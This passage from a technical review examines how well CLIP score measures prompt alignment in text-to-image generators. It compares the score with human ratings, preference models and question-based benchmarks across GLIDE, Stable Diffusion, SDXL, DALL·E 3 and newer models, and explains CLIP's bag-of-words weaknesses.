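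Otani and colleagues offered the CLIP loss as a probable explanation and did not retrain LAFITE without it. An earlier experiment by Nichol and colleagues is closer to a direct test. A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in many steps, and guidance pushes each step toward the caption. Nichol and colleagues compared two kinds on the full GLIDE model:

- **CLIP guidance** changes each step in the direction that raises the match between the unfinished image and the caption, according to a CLIP model trained on noisy images.
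- **Classifier-free guidance** uses no CLIP model. The generator predicts the next step with and without the caption, and the method exaggerates the difference.

CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score much more than classifier-free guidance did. Nichol and colleagues suspected that it was finding adversarial examples, images that score high without matching their captions well, so they asked people which of two images matched the caption better. Based on the resulting ratings, classifier-free guidance would beat CLIP guidance in about 62% of comparisons on caption match and about 71% on realism. CLIP guidance would beat no guidance in about 69% of comparisons on caption match. As with LAFITE, optimizing for CLIP improved the images, but by less than the CLIP score suggested.

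The images were guided by a ViT-L CLIP model that Nichol and colleagues trained themselves, but scored with the public ViT-B/16 CLIP model. So scoring with a different version of CLIP doesn't remove the advantage of a generator optimized for CLIP.

#### Data that CLIP has already filtered

Otani and colleagues point out that Stable Diffusion scored higher than the photographs even though it was trained without a CLIP loss. But CLIP still influenced the model. Its text encoder is CLIP's ViT-L/14, and its training images came from LAION-5B, a public collection of image-text pairs from the web that CLIP helped select.

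Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, started with about 50 billion images and their alt text from web pages. They computed the cosine similarity of each image-text pair with CLIP ViT-B/32 (or a multilingual counterpart) and deleted English pairs below 0.28 and all others below 0.26. This removed about 90% of the data. One of the subsets used for Stable Diffusion also went through an aesthetic filter, a simple model that estimates how attractive an image is from its CLIP embedding.

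Other collections use similar cutoffs. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of CLIP filtering, reports a cutoff of 0.3 for the earlier LAION-400M. DataComp, a benchmark for building such datasets, keeps the top 30% of pairs, a cutoff of 0.281 with ViT-B/32 but 0.243 with ViT-L/14.

GLIDE and CogView2 images averaged a cosine of about 0.27 in Otani and colleagues' test, too low to pass LAION's filter for English pairs. Stable Diffusion learned almost entirely from pairs that passed, which probably taught it to make images that CLIP matches easily with their text. None of these studies trained the same generator with and without the filter, so they don't show how much of Stable Diffusion's 0.02 lead over the photographs came from the filter. DALL·E 2 depends on CLIP even more directly, because it turns the caption into a CLIP image embedding and then generates an image from that embedding.

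#### Captions that describe part of a photograph

Photographs are also at a disadvantage, however the generator was trained, because their captions leave out details. The instructions in *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015) were to describe the important parts of a scene and omit unimportant details. Each photograph has at least five such captions, and Otani and colleagues picked one at random. A caption about a man on a bicycle may leave out the parked cars, the shop signs and the dog, but CLIP's image embedding can reflect all of them, which can lower the cosine similarity even though the caption is correct.

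A generator gets only the caption, so it can draw a plain man on a plain bicycle with little else in the picture. CLIP may score that image higher than the photograph the caption describes. This advantage only helps a generator that is good enough to draw what the caption mentions. GLIDE and CogView2 were given the same captions and scored well below the photographs.

### Two text encoders that tied on COCO

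Google's Imagen team found a similar failure in 2022 while choosing a text encoder for their generator. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* compares CLIP's text encoder with T5-XXL, a language model trained only on text. The researchers trained small generators with each encoder and plotted CLIP score against FID on COCO captions at different guidance strengths, and the two encoders scored about the same.

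They then wrote DrawBench, a set of about 200 harder prompts in 11 categories. These include colors ("A black apple and a green backpack."), counting, positions, unlikely scenes ("A horse riding an astronaut."), misspellings, rare words and text that must appear in the image. For each prompt, raters saw eight images from each of two generators and said which set matched the prompt better or that they had no preference. Each category had 25 raters. Raters preferred the T5-XXL generator for alignment in all 11 categories.

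CLIP score also had some use here. It rose as the researchers replaced small versions of T5 with larger ones, and failed only to separate the two best encoders.

The COCO and DrawBench tests differed in more than their prompts, though. The COCO images came from generators with 300 million parameters and were scored automatically. People judged the DrawBench images, which came from generators with a billion parameters because the smaller ones had done badly on the harder prompts. The tie on COCO could therefore have come from easy captions, the metric, or the size of the generators.

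NVIDIA's *eDiff-I* (2022) helps to separate these explanations. Balaji, Nah and colleagues trained one generator with both text encoders, randomly switching each off during training so that the finished generator could work with T5 alone, CLIP alone or both. This removed generator size as a factor. They evaluated the generator with CLIP score and FID on COCO and on Visual Genome, another collection of described photographs.

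| Captions | Average length | T5 alone against CLIP alone |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | 10.62 words | Similar |
| Visual Genome | 61.92 words | T5 better |

Both rows used the same generator and metrics, and the longer captions were enough to reveal a difference. Easy captions can therefore produce a tie like Imagen's without a change in the metric. This evidence is limited because the comparison combined CLIP score with FID, so some of T5's advantage may have come from FID.

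Even on COCO, the generator did much better with both encoders than with either alone. CLIP alone and T5 alone tied, but Balaji and colleagues looked at the images and saw that the two made different mistakes. With CLIP alone, the main object was usually right, but composition, counting and written text were worse. With T5 alone, composition was better, but details of the main object, such as the breed of a dog, were worse. An average over short captions could give both the same score.

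### Easy prompts hide differences from any judge

Human ratings can also tie on easy prompts. The Imagen researchers asked raters whether each caption matched its image, and scored "yes" as 100, "somewhat" as 50 and "no" as 0. On 200 COCO captions, real photographs averaged 91.9 and Imagen's images 91.4, a difference within the margin of error. When the same study asked which image looked more real, raters chose Imagen's over the photograph only about 39% of the time, so they could still tell the images apart.

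Otani and colleagues' raters did separate Stable Diffusion's images from photographs on COCO. The Imagen result may differ because Imagen followed captions better than Stable Diffusion 1.4, or because a question with three answers was too coarse to pick up small errors that a five-point scale caught.

Suppose a perfect judge checks two generators. Generator A gets 98% of easy prompts and 60% of hard prompts right, and generator B gets 97% and 30%. On 1,000 easy prompts, the difference is 1 percentage point with a standard error of about 0.7, which could easily be chance. On 200 hard prompts, the difference is 30 points with a standard error of about 5. Since the judge is already perfect, a better one couldn't make the easy set nearly as informative as the smaller hard set. A similarity score also barely changes in response to some of the errors that remain.

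Generators can also be harder to tell apart when prompts are too hard. Otani and colleagues repeated their ratings on DrawBench, where Stable Diffusion averaged 3.99 for alignment. The other three generators averaged between 3.29 and 3.41, with no significant differences among them, although raters had separated all three on COCO. Agreement between raters on alignment also fell, from 0.48 on COCO to 0.19 on DrawBench, because it is hard to grade an image that fails badly or has a confusing prompt.

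## SDXL, DALL·E 3 and leaderboards of newer models

Developers most often need a score to compare a new generator with a good older one. SDXL and DALL·E 3, both from 2023, are good test cases because their developers published both CLIP scores and human judgments, and people clearly preferred the new generators.

### SDXL

SDXL is Stability AI's successor to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1. Its image network has 2.6 billion parameters, about three times as many as theirs, and it encodes the prompt with two CLIP text encoders instead of one. In *SDXL*, Podell, English and colleagues (2023) asked people to pick their favorite among images from four systems.

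| System | Share of picks |
|---|---|
| SDXL with refiner | 48.44% |
| SDXL | 36.93% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 7.91% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 6.71% |

The refiner is an optional second model that improves fine detail. The two versions of SDXL together received 85% of the picks.

Podell and colleagues also generated images for 10,000 COCO captions and scored them with a large open-source version of CLIP. SDXL's CLIP scores were only slightly higher than those of the two older models, and its FID was the worst of the three. Podell and colleagues concluded that the field needed additional metrics.

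This is weaker evidence against CLIP score than against FID. Raters chose the images they preferred, so SDXL may have won largely because its images looked better, not because they were better aligned with the prompts. Podell and colleagues asked about prompt adherence in a separate study, but it compared SDXL only with Midjourney 5.1. SDXL won 54.9% of those 17,153 comparisons, which doesn't show how much its alignment had improved over Stable Diffusion 1.5.

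### Guidance can move the score more than a new model does

Podell and colleagues plotted a curve of CLIP score against FID for each model, with one point per classifier-free guidance strength. Guidance changes the score so much that a single number per model would have been misleading.

Let D(x, c) be the generator's estimate of the finished image from a noisy image x with the caption c, and D(x) its estimate without a caption. At each step, guidance replaces the estimate with:

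D(x, c) + w × [D(x, c) − D(x)]

The bracketed term is the change the caption makes, and w is the guidance strength. If a pixel's brightness would be 0.5 without the caption and 0.6 with it, a strength of 3 gives 0.6 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.9. One network can learn both estimates if its developers replace the caption with a blank for some training images, for example 10%. Stronger guidance makes images fit the caption more closely but also makes them less varied.

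A table in *DiffusionNFT*, which introduces a way to fine-tune generators, lets readers compare the effect of guidance with the differences between models. The table also gives results on GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check whether the requested objects appear as the prompt describes them.

| Generator, in *DiffusionNFT* (2025) | CLIP score (plain cosine) | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
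| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, no guidance | 0.237 | 0.24 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with guidance | 0.285 | 0.63 |
| SDXL | 0.287 | 0.55 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.289 | 0.71 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.295 | 0.66 |

Turning on guidance raised one model's CLIP score by 0.048 and its GenEval result from 0.24 to 0.63, so CLIP score correctly reflected the improvement. It was much less informative about the differences among the four guided models. Their CLIP scores all lie within 0.010 of each other, although their GenEval results range from 0.55 to 0.71. SDXL, which had the lowest GenEval result, had a slightly higher CLIP score than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

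Two labs that test the same generator at different guidance strengths could therefore publish scores that differ more than the scores of two different generators. A fair comparison needs the same prompts, the same version of CLIP, and either a full curve for each model or a stated rule for choosing the guidance strength.

### DALL·E 3

OpenAI built DALL·E 3 on the idea that image generators follow prompts poorly because their training captions are poor. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues trained a model to write detailed captions, which they used for 95% of the training data. They compared DALL·E 3 with DALL·E 2 and with SDXL plus its refiner.

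| Test | DALL·E 3 | DALL·E 2 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score, 4,096 COCO captions | 32.0 | 31.4 | 30.5 |
| DrawBench, original prompts | 70.4% | 49.0% | 46.9% |
| DrawBench, expanded prompts | 81.0% | 52.4% | 51.1% |
| T2I-CompBench, colors | 81.1% | 59.2% | 61.9% |
| T2I-CompBench, shapes | 67.5% | 54.7% | 61.9% |
| T2I-CompBench, textures | 80.7% | 63.7% | 55.2% |

For DrawBench, GPT-V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, judged four images per prompt as correct or incorrect. In the second DrawBench test, GPT-4 first rewrote each prompt as a longer description for the generators, but GPT-V still judged the images against the original prompt. T2I-CompBench tests whether objects have the right properties, and its scores come from the variant of BLIP-VQA that uses a separate question for each object. These scores differed widely between generators, so a metric from the BLIP family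 can separate strong generators if its questions are specific.

All the tests put DALL·E 3 first, but they disagree about second place. DALL·E 2's CLIP score was 0.9 above SDXL's and 0.6 below DALL·E 3's. But when Betker and colleagues asked people to judge DrawBench images, SDXL came out ahead of DALL·E 2, with Elo ratings of −34.0 and −79.3. Elo ratings turn the results of many pairwise comparisons into one number per model, and a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The 45-point gap here means that raters would prefer SDXL about 56% of the time.

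That is a modest preference, and GPT-V gave DALL·E 2 a small lead on the same prompts. DALL·E 2's reliance on CLIP embeddings may also raise its CLIP score. Human raters preferred DALL·E 3 much more clearly. On 170 prompts typical of everyday use, its rating for following the prompt was 343 points above SDXL's, so raters would choose it over SDXL about 88% of the time.

The table compares CLIP scores on easy COCO captions with other judges' scores on harder prompts. Betker and colleagues did not publish CLIP scores for the harder prompts, so part of the difference between the rows may come from the prompts, as in Imagen's comparison of text encoders.

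The same researchers found CLIP score useful during development. They trained three otherwise identical generators, one each on web captions, short synthetic captions and detailed synthetic captions, and scored 50,000 images from each. Both generators trained on synthetic captions scored markedly higher than the one trained on web captions when the images were scored against detailed captions, but only slightly higher against web captions. The type of scoring caption also affected scores more than the choice of generator did. The plotted scores run from about 26 to 27 with web captions and from about 31 to 33.5 with detailed ones.

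### Rankings of models by people and by metrics

A more systematic test compares a metric's ranking of many generators with people's ranking. *Evaluating Text-to-Image Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* (Koo, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to its own metric, cFreD. Unlike FID, cFreD takes the prompts into account. A generator that drew a cat for every dog prompt and a dog for every cat prompt could still get a nearly perfect FID, but cFreD would penalize the swap.

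One of their tests used the PartiPrompts Arena, a website where people chose between images that four generators made from the same 1,600 prompts.

| Generator | Human preference rate | CLIP score | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 69.84% | 32.79 | 28.63 |
| Kandinsky 2 | 46.10% | 32.62 | 28.13 |
| Würstchen | 42.68% | 31.72 | 27.79 |
| Karlo | 29.21% | 33.01 | 26.56 |

Koo and colleagues report squared correlations with the human results of 0.12 for CLIP score, 0.73 for cFreD and 0.83 for HPSv2, a preference model. Squared correlations run from 0 to 1 and don't show whether a relationship is positive or negative. Recalculating them from the four averages gives almost exactly 0 for CLIP score and roughly confirms the other two.

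Four generators are very few for a correlation. CLIP score ranked three of them in the same order as people did, and its failure comes entirely from the fourth, Karlo, which it ranked first and people liked least.

The figure for cFreD deserves some skepticism too. cFreD needs reference images, and the arena had no suitable ones, so Koo and colleagues used the image that people had preferred for each prompt. This favors metrics that measure closeness to those images, including cFreD and FID. HPSv2 doesn't get this advantage because it needs no reference images. Koo and colleagues also chose cFreD's encoders after trying every combination of 43 image models and 43 text models.

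Koo and colleagues' second test used nine newer generators and 1,000 COCO captions. The human rankings came from Elo ratings in a public arena, where people had voted on images made from other prompts.

| Generator | Arena Elo | CLIP score | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 1083 | 30.72 | 30.74 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 1073 | 31.11 | 26.52 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 1069 | 31.74 | 30.07 |
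| Playground 2.5 | 997 | 31.03 | 31.56 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 944 | 31.68 | 29.80 |
| SDXL | 890 | 31.70 | 28.34 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 752 | 31.42 | 26.58 |
| Janus Pro | 740 | 30.99 | 26.22 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 664 | 31.21 | 26.15 |

The nine CLIP scores lie within about one point of each other. Their squared correlation with the Elo ratings is 0.00, and they agree with the ratings on the order of 17 of the 36 possible pairs, about as many as expected by chance. FLUX.1-dev had the lowest CLIP score but the highest Elo rating, which implies that people would prefer it to Stable Diffusion 1.5 in about 92% of comparisons.

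The newer metrics also did worse here than on the arena's four generators. cFreD's correlation fell to 0.33 and HPSv2's to 0.48, although HPSv2 still ordered 81% of the pairs correctly and cFreD 67%. In the supplement to *Evaluating Text-to-Image Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance*, cFreD's correlation on these prompts ranges from about 0 to 0.30 depending on the encoders.

Combining FID and CLIP score didn't solve the problem. Koo and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of the two to the nine generators, and it ordered 60% of the pairs correctly. On HPDv2, an older collection of images with human rankings, the same weighted sum ordered only 30% correctly.

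CLIP score alone did even worse on HPDv2. It ordered only 7 of 45 pairs correctly, so its squared correlation of 0.63 reflects a strong negative relationship. But this result deserves little weight, because the human ranking in that test puts GLIDE above real photographs and Stable Diffusion 1.4 below CogView2, the reverse of what Otani and colleagues' raters found.

### What HPSv2 learned that CLIP did not

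HPSv2 is an open-source CLIP model fine-tuned on people's choices between images made from the same prompt, to give the preferred image the higher similarity to the prompt. Like CLIP score, its score is the cosine of an image embedding and a text embedding. PickScore and the original HPS work the same way.

The nine generators' average HPSv2 scores range from 26.15 to 31.56, or cosines of about 0.26 to 0.32. A score can therefore stay around 0.3, far below 1, and still rank generators fairly well if its differences follow image quality. Whether they do depends largely on how the scoring model was trained.

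Two images of a dog on a beach can both match the same caption well, so CLIP's training did little to teach it which one is better. HPSv2 was trained to choose the better of two such images, and comparing generators on the same prompts requires the same kind of choice.

These results don't show that fine-tuning can fix every weakness of a cosine, because the human rankings record which image people preferred, and that depends partly on how the image looks. Koo and colleagues also tested the Aesthetic Score, which estimates how attractive an image is without reading the prompt. It ordered 72% of pairs of the nine generators as people did, against 47% for CLIP score. A metric that ignores the prompt can't measure alignment, so much of what these rankings measure must be appearance. CLIP score could therefore do badly on them and still measure alignment reasonably well.

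Preference scores can also rise while alignment falls. In *DiffusionNFT*, one fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium raised its PickScore from 22.34 to 23.50 and its HPSv2.1 score from 0.279 to 0.316, but lowered its score on GenEval, which measures alignment, from 0.63 to 0.54.

Koo and colleagues point out that preference models can also become outdated, because they learn from images made by older generators and people's tastes change. *DiffusionNFT* reports HPSv2.1 scores of 0.274 for FLUX.1-dev and 0.280 for SDXL, although arena voters ranked FLUX.1-dev well above SDXL.

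### Score tables from 2025 and 2026

Several recent publications contain tables in which an older or smaller generator gets a higher CLIP score than a stronger one.

In *Long-Text-to-Image Generation via Compositional Prompt Decomposition*, Huang, Lin and Du (2026) present PRISM, a method that splits a long prompt into parts. They test it on DetailMaster, a benchmark whose prompts average 285 tokens (words or pieces of words). Vision-language models check the images for each requested detail.

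| Generator | CLIP score | Characters in the right place | Spatial relations correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (2024) | 34.97 | 26.69% | 28.90% |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 33.85 | 31.01% | 37.14% |
| FLUX.1-dev (2024) | 33.30 | 31.62% | 35.31% |

Of the three generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium has the highest CLIP score but the lowest results on both kinds of detail. Adding PRISM raised its share of correct spatial relations from 28.90% to 31.98% but lowered its CLIP score by 2 points. Huang and colleagues call CLIPScore unreliable for long prompts, and these prompts are much longer than CLIP's text encoder can process. They also tested VQAScore, a question-based metric, and the three generators scored within about 1 point of each other. On HPSv3, a newer preference model, Qwen-Image scored only 8.56, against 13.39 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. So the evidence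 that Qwen-Image is better here comes from DetailMaster's separate checks.

CLIP score can rank models in the wrong order even without long prompts. *SANA 1.5* (2025) compares the original SANA from 2024, a fast generator with 0.6 billion parameters, with FLUX.1-dev, which has 12 billion. On 30,000 Midjourney images and their prompts, SANA had the higher CLIP score (28.36 against 27.47). FLUX.1-dev was slightly ahead on two alignment benchmarks, GenEval (0.67 against 0.64) and DPG-Bench (84.0 against 83.6). The SANA team stresses GenEval because it better reflects alignment and leaves more room for improvement.

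*SD3.5-Flash* (Bandyopadhyay, Entezari et al., 2025) compares two- and four-step generators with models that take 50 steps. CLIP scores on 30,000 COCO captions range from 31.16 to 32.00, while GenEval scores range from 0.54 to 0.77. Among the two-step models, SDXL-HyperSD has the highest CLIP score (31.97) but a GenEval score of 0.55, while SANA-Sprint 0.6B has one of the lowest CLIP scores (31.39) and the best GenEval score (0.77).

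However, the human study in *SD3.5-Flash* gives some support to the near-tie. In it, 124 people compared images from the paper's model and competing models on 507 prompts. Prompt adherence differed by less than 1.6%, although people did see differences in image quality. These generators may really be about equally aligned on ordinary prompts. GenEval's short, strict prompts may expose errors that people rarely notice.

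*DiffusionNFT* also provides a counterexample. Its CLIP scores rank FLUX.1-dev first, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large second and SDXL third, the same order as the arena's voters. In Koo and colleagues' test, FLUX.1-dev had the lowest CLIP score of the three. The two tests used different setups, so the CLIP ranking of strong generators can depend on how the test is run.

Some researchers have switched to a different version of CLIP. *Shortcutting Pre-trained Flow Matching Diffusion Models is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) replaced OpenAI's CLIP with a version called Jina because OpenAI's versions often disagreed with people about low-quality images. The paper supports this with one representative example, in which the caption mentions grass and OpenAI's versions favor an image of green land with no grass. Jina was the only version tested that agreed with people. Choosing a metric because it agrees with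 the researchers' own impressions could also introduce bias.

*EIDT-V* (Jagpal, Chen and Namboodiri, 2025), a paper on video generation, includes CLIP scores only for completeness and notes that they vary little between models, "as expected". The score is still common, though. *LinCa* (2026), which presents a method for speeding up generators, uses it as its measure of alignment for FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image.

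### How many prompts a small difference needs

Suppose generator A has an average cosine of 0.276, generator B has an average of 0.271, and the scores of single images have a standard deviation of 0.03. The difference of 0.005 is 0.17 standard deviations, which is called the effect size. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random image from A would outscore a random image from B only about 55% of the time.

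If each generator gets its own n prompts, the standard error of the difference is 0.03 × √(2/n). Researchers usually call a difference significant when it is at least about two standard errors from zero.

| Prompts per generator | Standard error | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0042 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.0013 | 3.7 |
| 30,000 | 0.00024 | 20 |

With 100 prompts, the difference could easily be chance, and a test of that size would detect it only about 22% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 565 prompts per generator, so 1,000 is more than enough.

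It is more efficient to give both generators the same prompts and compare the scores prompt by prompt. Some prompts score high with almost any generator and others score low, but this variation mostly cancels out in a paired comparison because it affects both scores. If r is the correlation between the two generators' scores across prompts, the standard deviation of the differences is 0.03 × √(2 × (1 − r)).

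With a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of the per-prompt differences is 0.019. The standard error with 100 prompts is then 0.0019, so the same difference of 0.005 is 2.6 standard errors from zero. Detecting it 80% of the time takes only about 113 prompts.

*Training-Free Hidden-State Refinement for Flow-Matching Image Generators* (2026) uses this design. It compares the original and changed versions of a generator on 1,618 prompts, starting both from the same random noise for each prompt. The shared noise makes the paired images more alike, which should raise the correlation further. This works best for versions of one model, because unrelated generators can produce completely different pictures from the same noise.

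*LinCa* tests compressed versions of FLUX.1-dev on 200 DrawBench prompts. With so few prompts, an unpaired comparison couldn't reliably distinguish scores less than about 0.6 apart on the hundred-point scale. A paired comparison could detect smaller gaps, but only if the researchers analyze the score difference for each prompt and not just the two averages.

A statistically significant difference would probably appear again with new prompts of the same kind, but it doesn't show that the higher-scoring generator is better. If single scores have a standard deviation of 3 points on the 100-point scale, SDXL-HyperSD's lead of 0.58 over SANA-Sprint on 30,000 captions is about 24 standard errors, and Stable Diffusion 1.5's lead of 0.49 over FLUX.1-dev on 1,000 captions is almost four. Both leads are very unlikely to be chance, and both conflict with the other evidence about which generator is better.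 More prompts wouldn't correct the order, because the error comes from what CLIP rewards or from settings such as guidance.

Effect sizes also let us compare tests that use different units. With the same standard deviation of 3 points, DALL·E 3's 0.6-point lead over DALL·E 2 in CLIP score is an effect size of 0.2. On DrawBench's original prompts, where each image is either correct or incorrect, DALL·E 3 scored 70.4% and DALL·E 2 scored 49.0%, an effect size of about 0.45. The CLIP difference is almost certainly real, because with 4,096 captions it is about nine standard errors from zero. But its effect size is less than half the one on DrawBench, and 0.6 points is much less than the 4.8 that guidance added to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

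## Prompts with several objects and attributes

Arena votes reflect both alignment and appearance, so they can't show how well a metric measures alignment alone. Ratings of alignment are a more direct test, especially on prompts that name several objects and describe each one. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) ran such a test on 12 automatic metrics, using 2,400 generated images and eight kinds of prompt.

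### How closely CLIP and BLIP-2 follow human ratings

The prompts, images and human ratings come from *T2I-CompBench++* (2023), an extended version of the benchmark that OpenAI used to test DALL·E 3. Three kinds of prompt test attribute binding, for color, shape and texture, as in "a green bench and a red car". Two test the positions of objects, one in 2D and the other in depth (3D). The others test actions ("a man holding a guitar"), counting ("five birds on a branch") and complex descriptions.

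Kasaei and colleagues measured agreement with Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings have the same order, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Kind of prompt | CLIP | BLIP-2 | Best metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 0.282 | 0.250 | 0.772 (DA Score) |
| Shape | 0.291 | 0.287 | 0.520 (ImageReward) |
| Texture | 0.535 | 0.546 | 0.734 (ImageReward) |
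| 2D position | 0.369 | 0.369 | 0.533 (VQAScore) |
| 3D position | 0.315 | 0.416 | 0.427 (DSG) |
| Action | 0.439 | 0.353 | 0.535 (HPS) |
| Counting | 0.223 | 0.366 | 0.526 (TIFA) |
| Complex | 0.276 | 0.235 | 0.638 (VQAScore) |

ImageReward and HPS are preference models, and the other metrics in the last column are question-based. If the 2,400 images divide evenly, each correlation is computed from 300 images and has a standard error of about 0.05. The gaps on color and complex prompts are too large to be due to chance, but the gap between BLIP-2 and DSG on 3D positions is too small to distinguish from chance.

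CLIP score never ranked among the top three metrics by Spearman correlation, but on 2D positions it beat four of the five question-based metrics. On actions it had the highest Pearson correlation (0.651), which measures how well a straight line fits the two sets of scores. A few images with extreme scores can raise it a lot, which may be why the Spearman result is lower.

Preference training didn't solve the color problem either. HPS and PickScore had color correlations of only 0.219 and 0.263.

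Kasaei and colleagues also predicted the human scores from all 12 metrics at once. CLIP score's weight was zero for four kinds of prompt, negative for three and positive only for actions. The metrics overlap, so the individual weights are hard to interpret, but CLIP score seems to add little once the other metrics are available.

Kasaei and colleagues describe the score in the BLIP-2 column as a comparison between the prompt and a caption that BLIP-2 writes for the image, so it is weak evidence about BLIP's ITC and ITM scores. Such a comparison can fail on colors. In an example from *T2I-CompBench++*, the prompt asks for "yellow curtains and a blue chair", but the caption mentions a table, a chair and curtains without any colors.

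Kasaei and colleagues also used old generators, namely Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2 and four methods from 2023 or earlier that try to make such generators follow prompts better. These systems often leave out whole objects, which a similarity score can detect more easily than a misplaced color. The results may therefore overstate how well CLIP score works on current generators.

### Scores that bunch in the middle and scores that bunch at the top

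Kasaei and colleagues plotted the distribution of each metric's scores across the images. Most CLIP, HPS and BLIP-2 scores fell between 0.25 and 0.5, a compressed range, which is likely given how CLIP is trained. ImageReward scores spread more widely, from about 0.15 to 0.8.

Scores from the question-based metrics bunched near 1 because their answers are close to a plain yes or no, and many images pass every question. These metrics catch clear errors well but can't easily separate two generators that both pass nearly every question. This problem has grown as generators have improved.

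A narrow range of scores doesn't by itself explain the weak correlations on color. HPS and CLIP score have similarly narrow ranges, but HPS did much better on shape (0.440 against 0.291) and counting (0.471 against 0.223).

### Why a swapped caption can get the same score

If a model made its text embedding by adding up one list of numbers per word, the captions "a red cube and a blue ball" and "a blue cube and a red ball" would get the same embedding, because they contain the same words. Both captions would then have the same cosine with an image of a red cube and a blue ball, or with any other image. Researchers call such a model a bag-of-words model, because it keeps the words and discards their order.

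CLIP's text encoder reads the words in order, so it can give the two captions different embeddings. But training does little to make the encoders match the image to the right one. In the idealized batch described earlier, the matching caption had a cosine of 0.30, the other 32,767 captions had 0.15, and the loss was 0.01. Those other captions describe things like beaches and birthday cakes, so the encoders can reject them by detecting a cube and a ball, and also encoding which one is red would hardly lower the loss.

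If the batch also included the swapped caption, scoring 0.30 as well, the right caption would get at most half of the probability and the loss would be about 0.70. Lowering the swapped caption's score to 0.25 would reduce the loss to about 0.02. Training on such batches would quickly teach the encoders to tell the two captions apart, but a random batch from 400 million web pairs almost never contains both. Incomplete captions also encourage an object bias, which makes the encoders less likely to learn the difference.

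Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested whether models can match images to captions without using word order. They shuffled the words in captions from COCO and Flickr30k, a similar collection, and had models match the captions to images. In another test, they cut each image into nine pieces and rearranged them. Most models lost little accuracy in either test. Contrastive training rewards the same kind of matching, so a model can do well in training without learning which property belongs to which object.

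This can hide large differences between generators. Suppose generator A puts the colors on the right objects in 90% of its images and generator B in only 50%. If correct images average 0.301 and images with swapped colors average 0.299, A averages 0.3008 and B 0.3000. With a standard deviation of 0.03 for single images, the difference in average scores would reach two standard errors only after about 11,000 prompts per generator, while a person could see that A is better after a few dozen images.

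### Early tests of word order and binding

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) contains 400 handmade examples. Each has two images and two captions with the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A model passes the text test if it scores the right caption higher for both images, and the image test if it scores the right image higher for both captions. It passes the group test if it passes both.

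| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.50% | 88.50% | 85.50% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 30.75% | 10.50% | 8.00% |
| Random scores | 25.00% | 25.00% | 16.67% |

The image test is closest to comparing generators because it keeps the caption fixed and changes the picture. CLIP did worse than random scores on this test. A model that scores the same image higher for both captions always fails, whereas random scores sometimes favor a different image for each caption. Thrush and colleagues saw this preference for one image most clearly when both images came from the same photo series, where most models failed every group test.

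Winoground is small, and some of its examples test more than word order, such as an understanding of idioms. Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a much larger benchmark called ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order). Its attribution test has 28,748 cases, each with a photograph, a correct caption and a caption with the attributes swapped. Guessing would score 50%. CLIP scored 62% and BLIP 88%.

BLIP did far worse on relations. It chose the right order for 66% of spatial relations and 56% of verbs. For a photo of a horse eating grass, it gave "the grass is eating the horse" a probability of 81%. CLIP got 56% on spatial relations and 61% on verbs.

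Some of ARO's wrong captions are absurd, such as "the open cat and the crouched door". A model could reject that caption as nonsense without using the image, so a high score on the attribution test doesn't prove that the model matches attributes to the right objects. SugarCrepe, a later benchmark, uses wrong captions that are fluent and sensible.

### Is the information missing, or lost in the comparison?

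A failed match could mean that the embeddings don't record which object is red, or that they record it in a way that cosine similarity can't use. If the information is missing, only retraining the encoders could help. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested both possibilities on computer-generated scenes with two objects in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*.

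Given an image, its correct caption and a caption with the attributes swapped, CLIP scored the correct caption higher in 50% to 56% of cases across three datasets. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Then they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict, for example, the color of the cube from one frozen embedding. The probes never compared an image with a text. On CLEVR, a dataset of simple shapes in eight possible colors, guessing would get 12% right. The probes got 96% right from image embeddings and 100% from text embeddings, on combinations of color and object that they hadn't seen in training.

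As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to recognize the attributes in a scene without connecting them to objects. Probes on those embeddings still scored 66% on images and 85% on text. A high probe score is therefore only partial evidence of binding, and the image score is more convincing because it exceeds the control by more.

Another experiment tested whether CLIP could detect a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. The same colors and shapes are present with or without the red sphere. A classifier trained on CLIP's image embeddings was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects, but comparing the same embeddings with captions did no better than chance.

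The researchers then tried to repair the comparison without changing the encoders. Their method, LABCLIP, multiplies the text embedding c by a learned table of numbers A before comparing it with the image embedding v:

score = v · (A c)

For ViT-B/32, A is a 512-by-512 matrix with about 262,000 parameters, compared with 151 million in the whole model. Training A with swapped captions in each batch raised the share of correct choices between the right and swapped captions from 58% to 95% on CLEVR, and from 50% to 94% on one of the other datasets.

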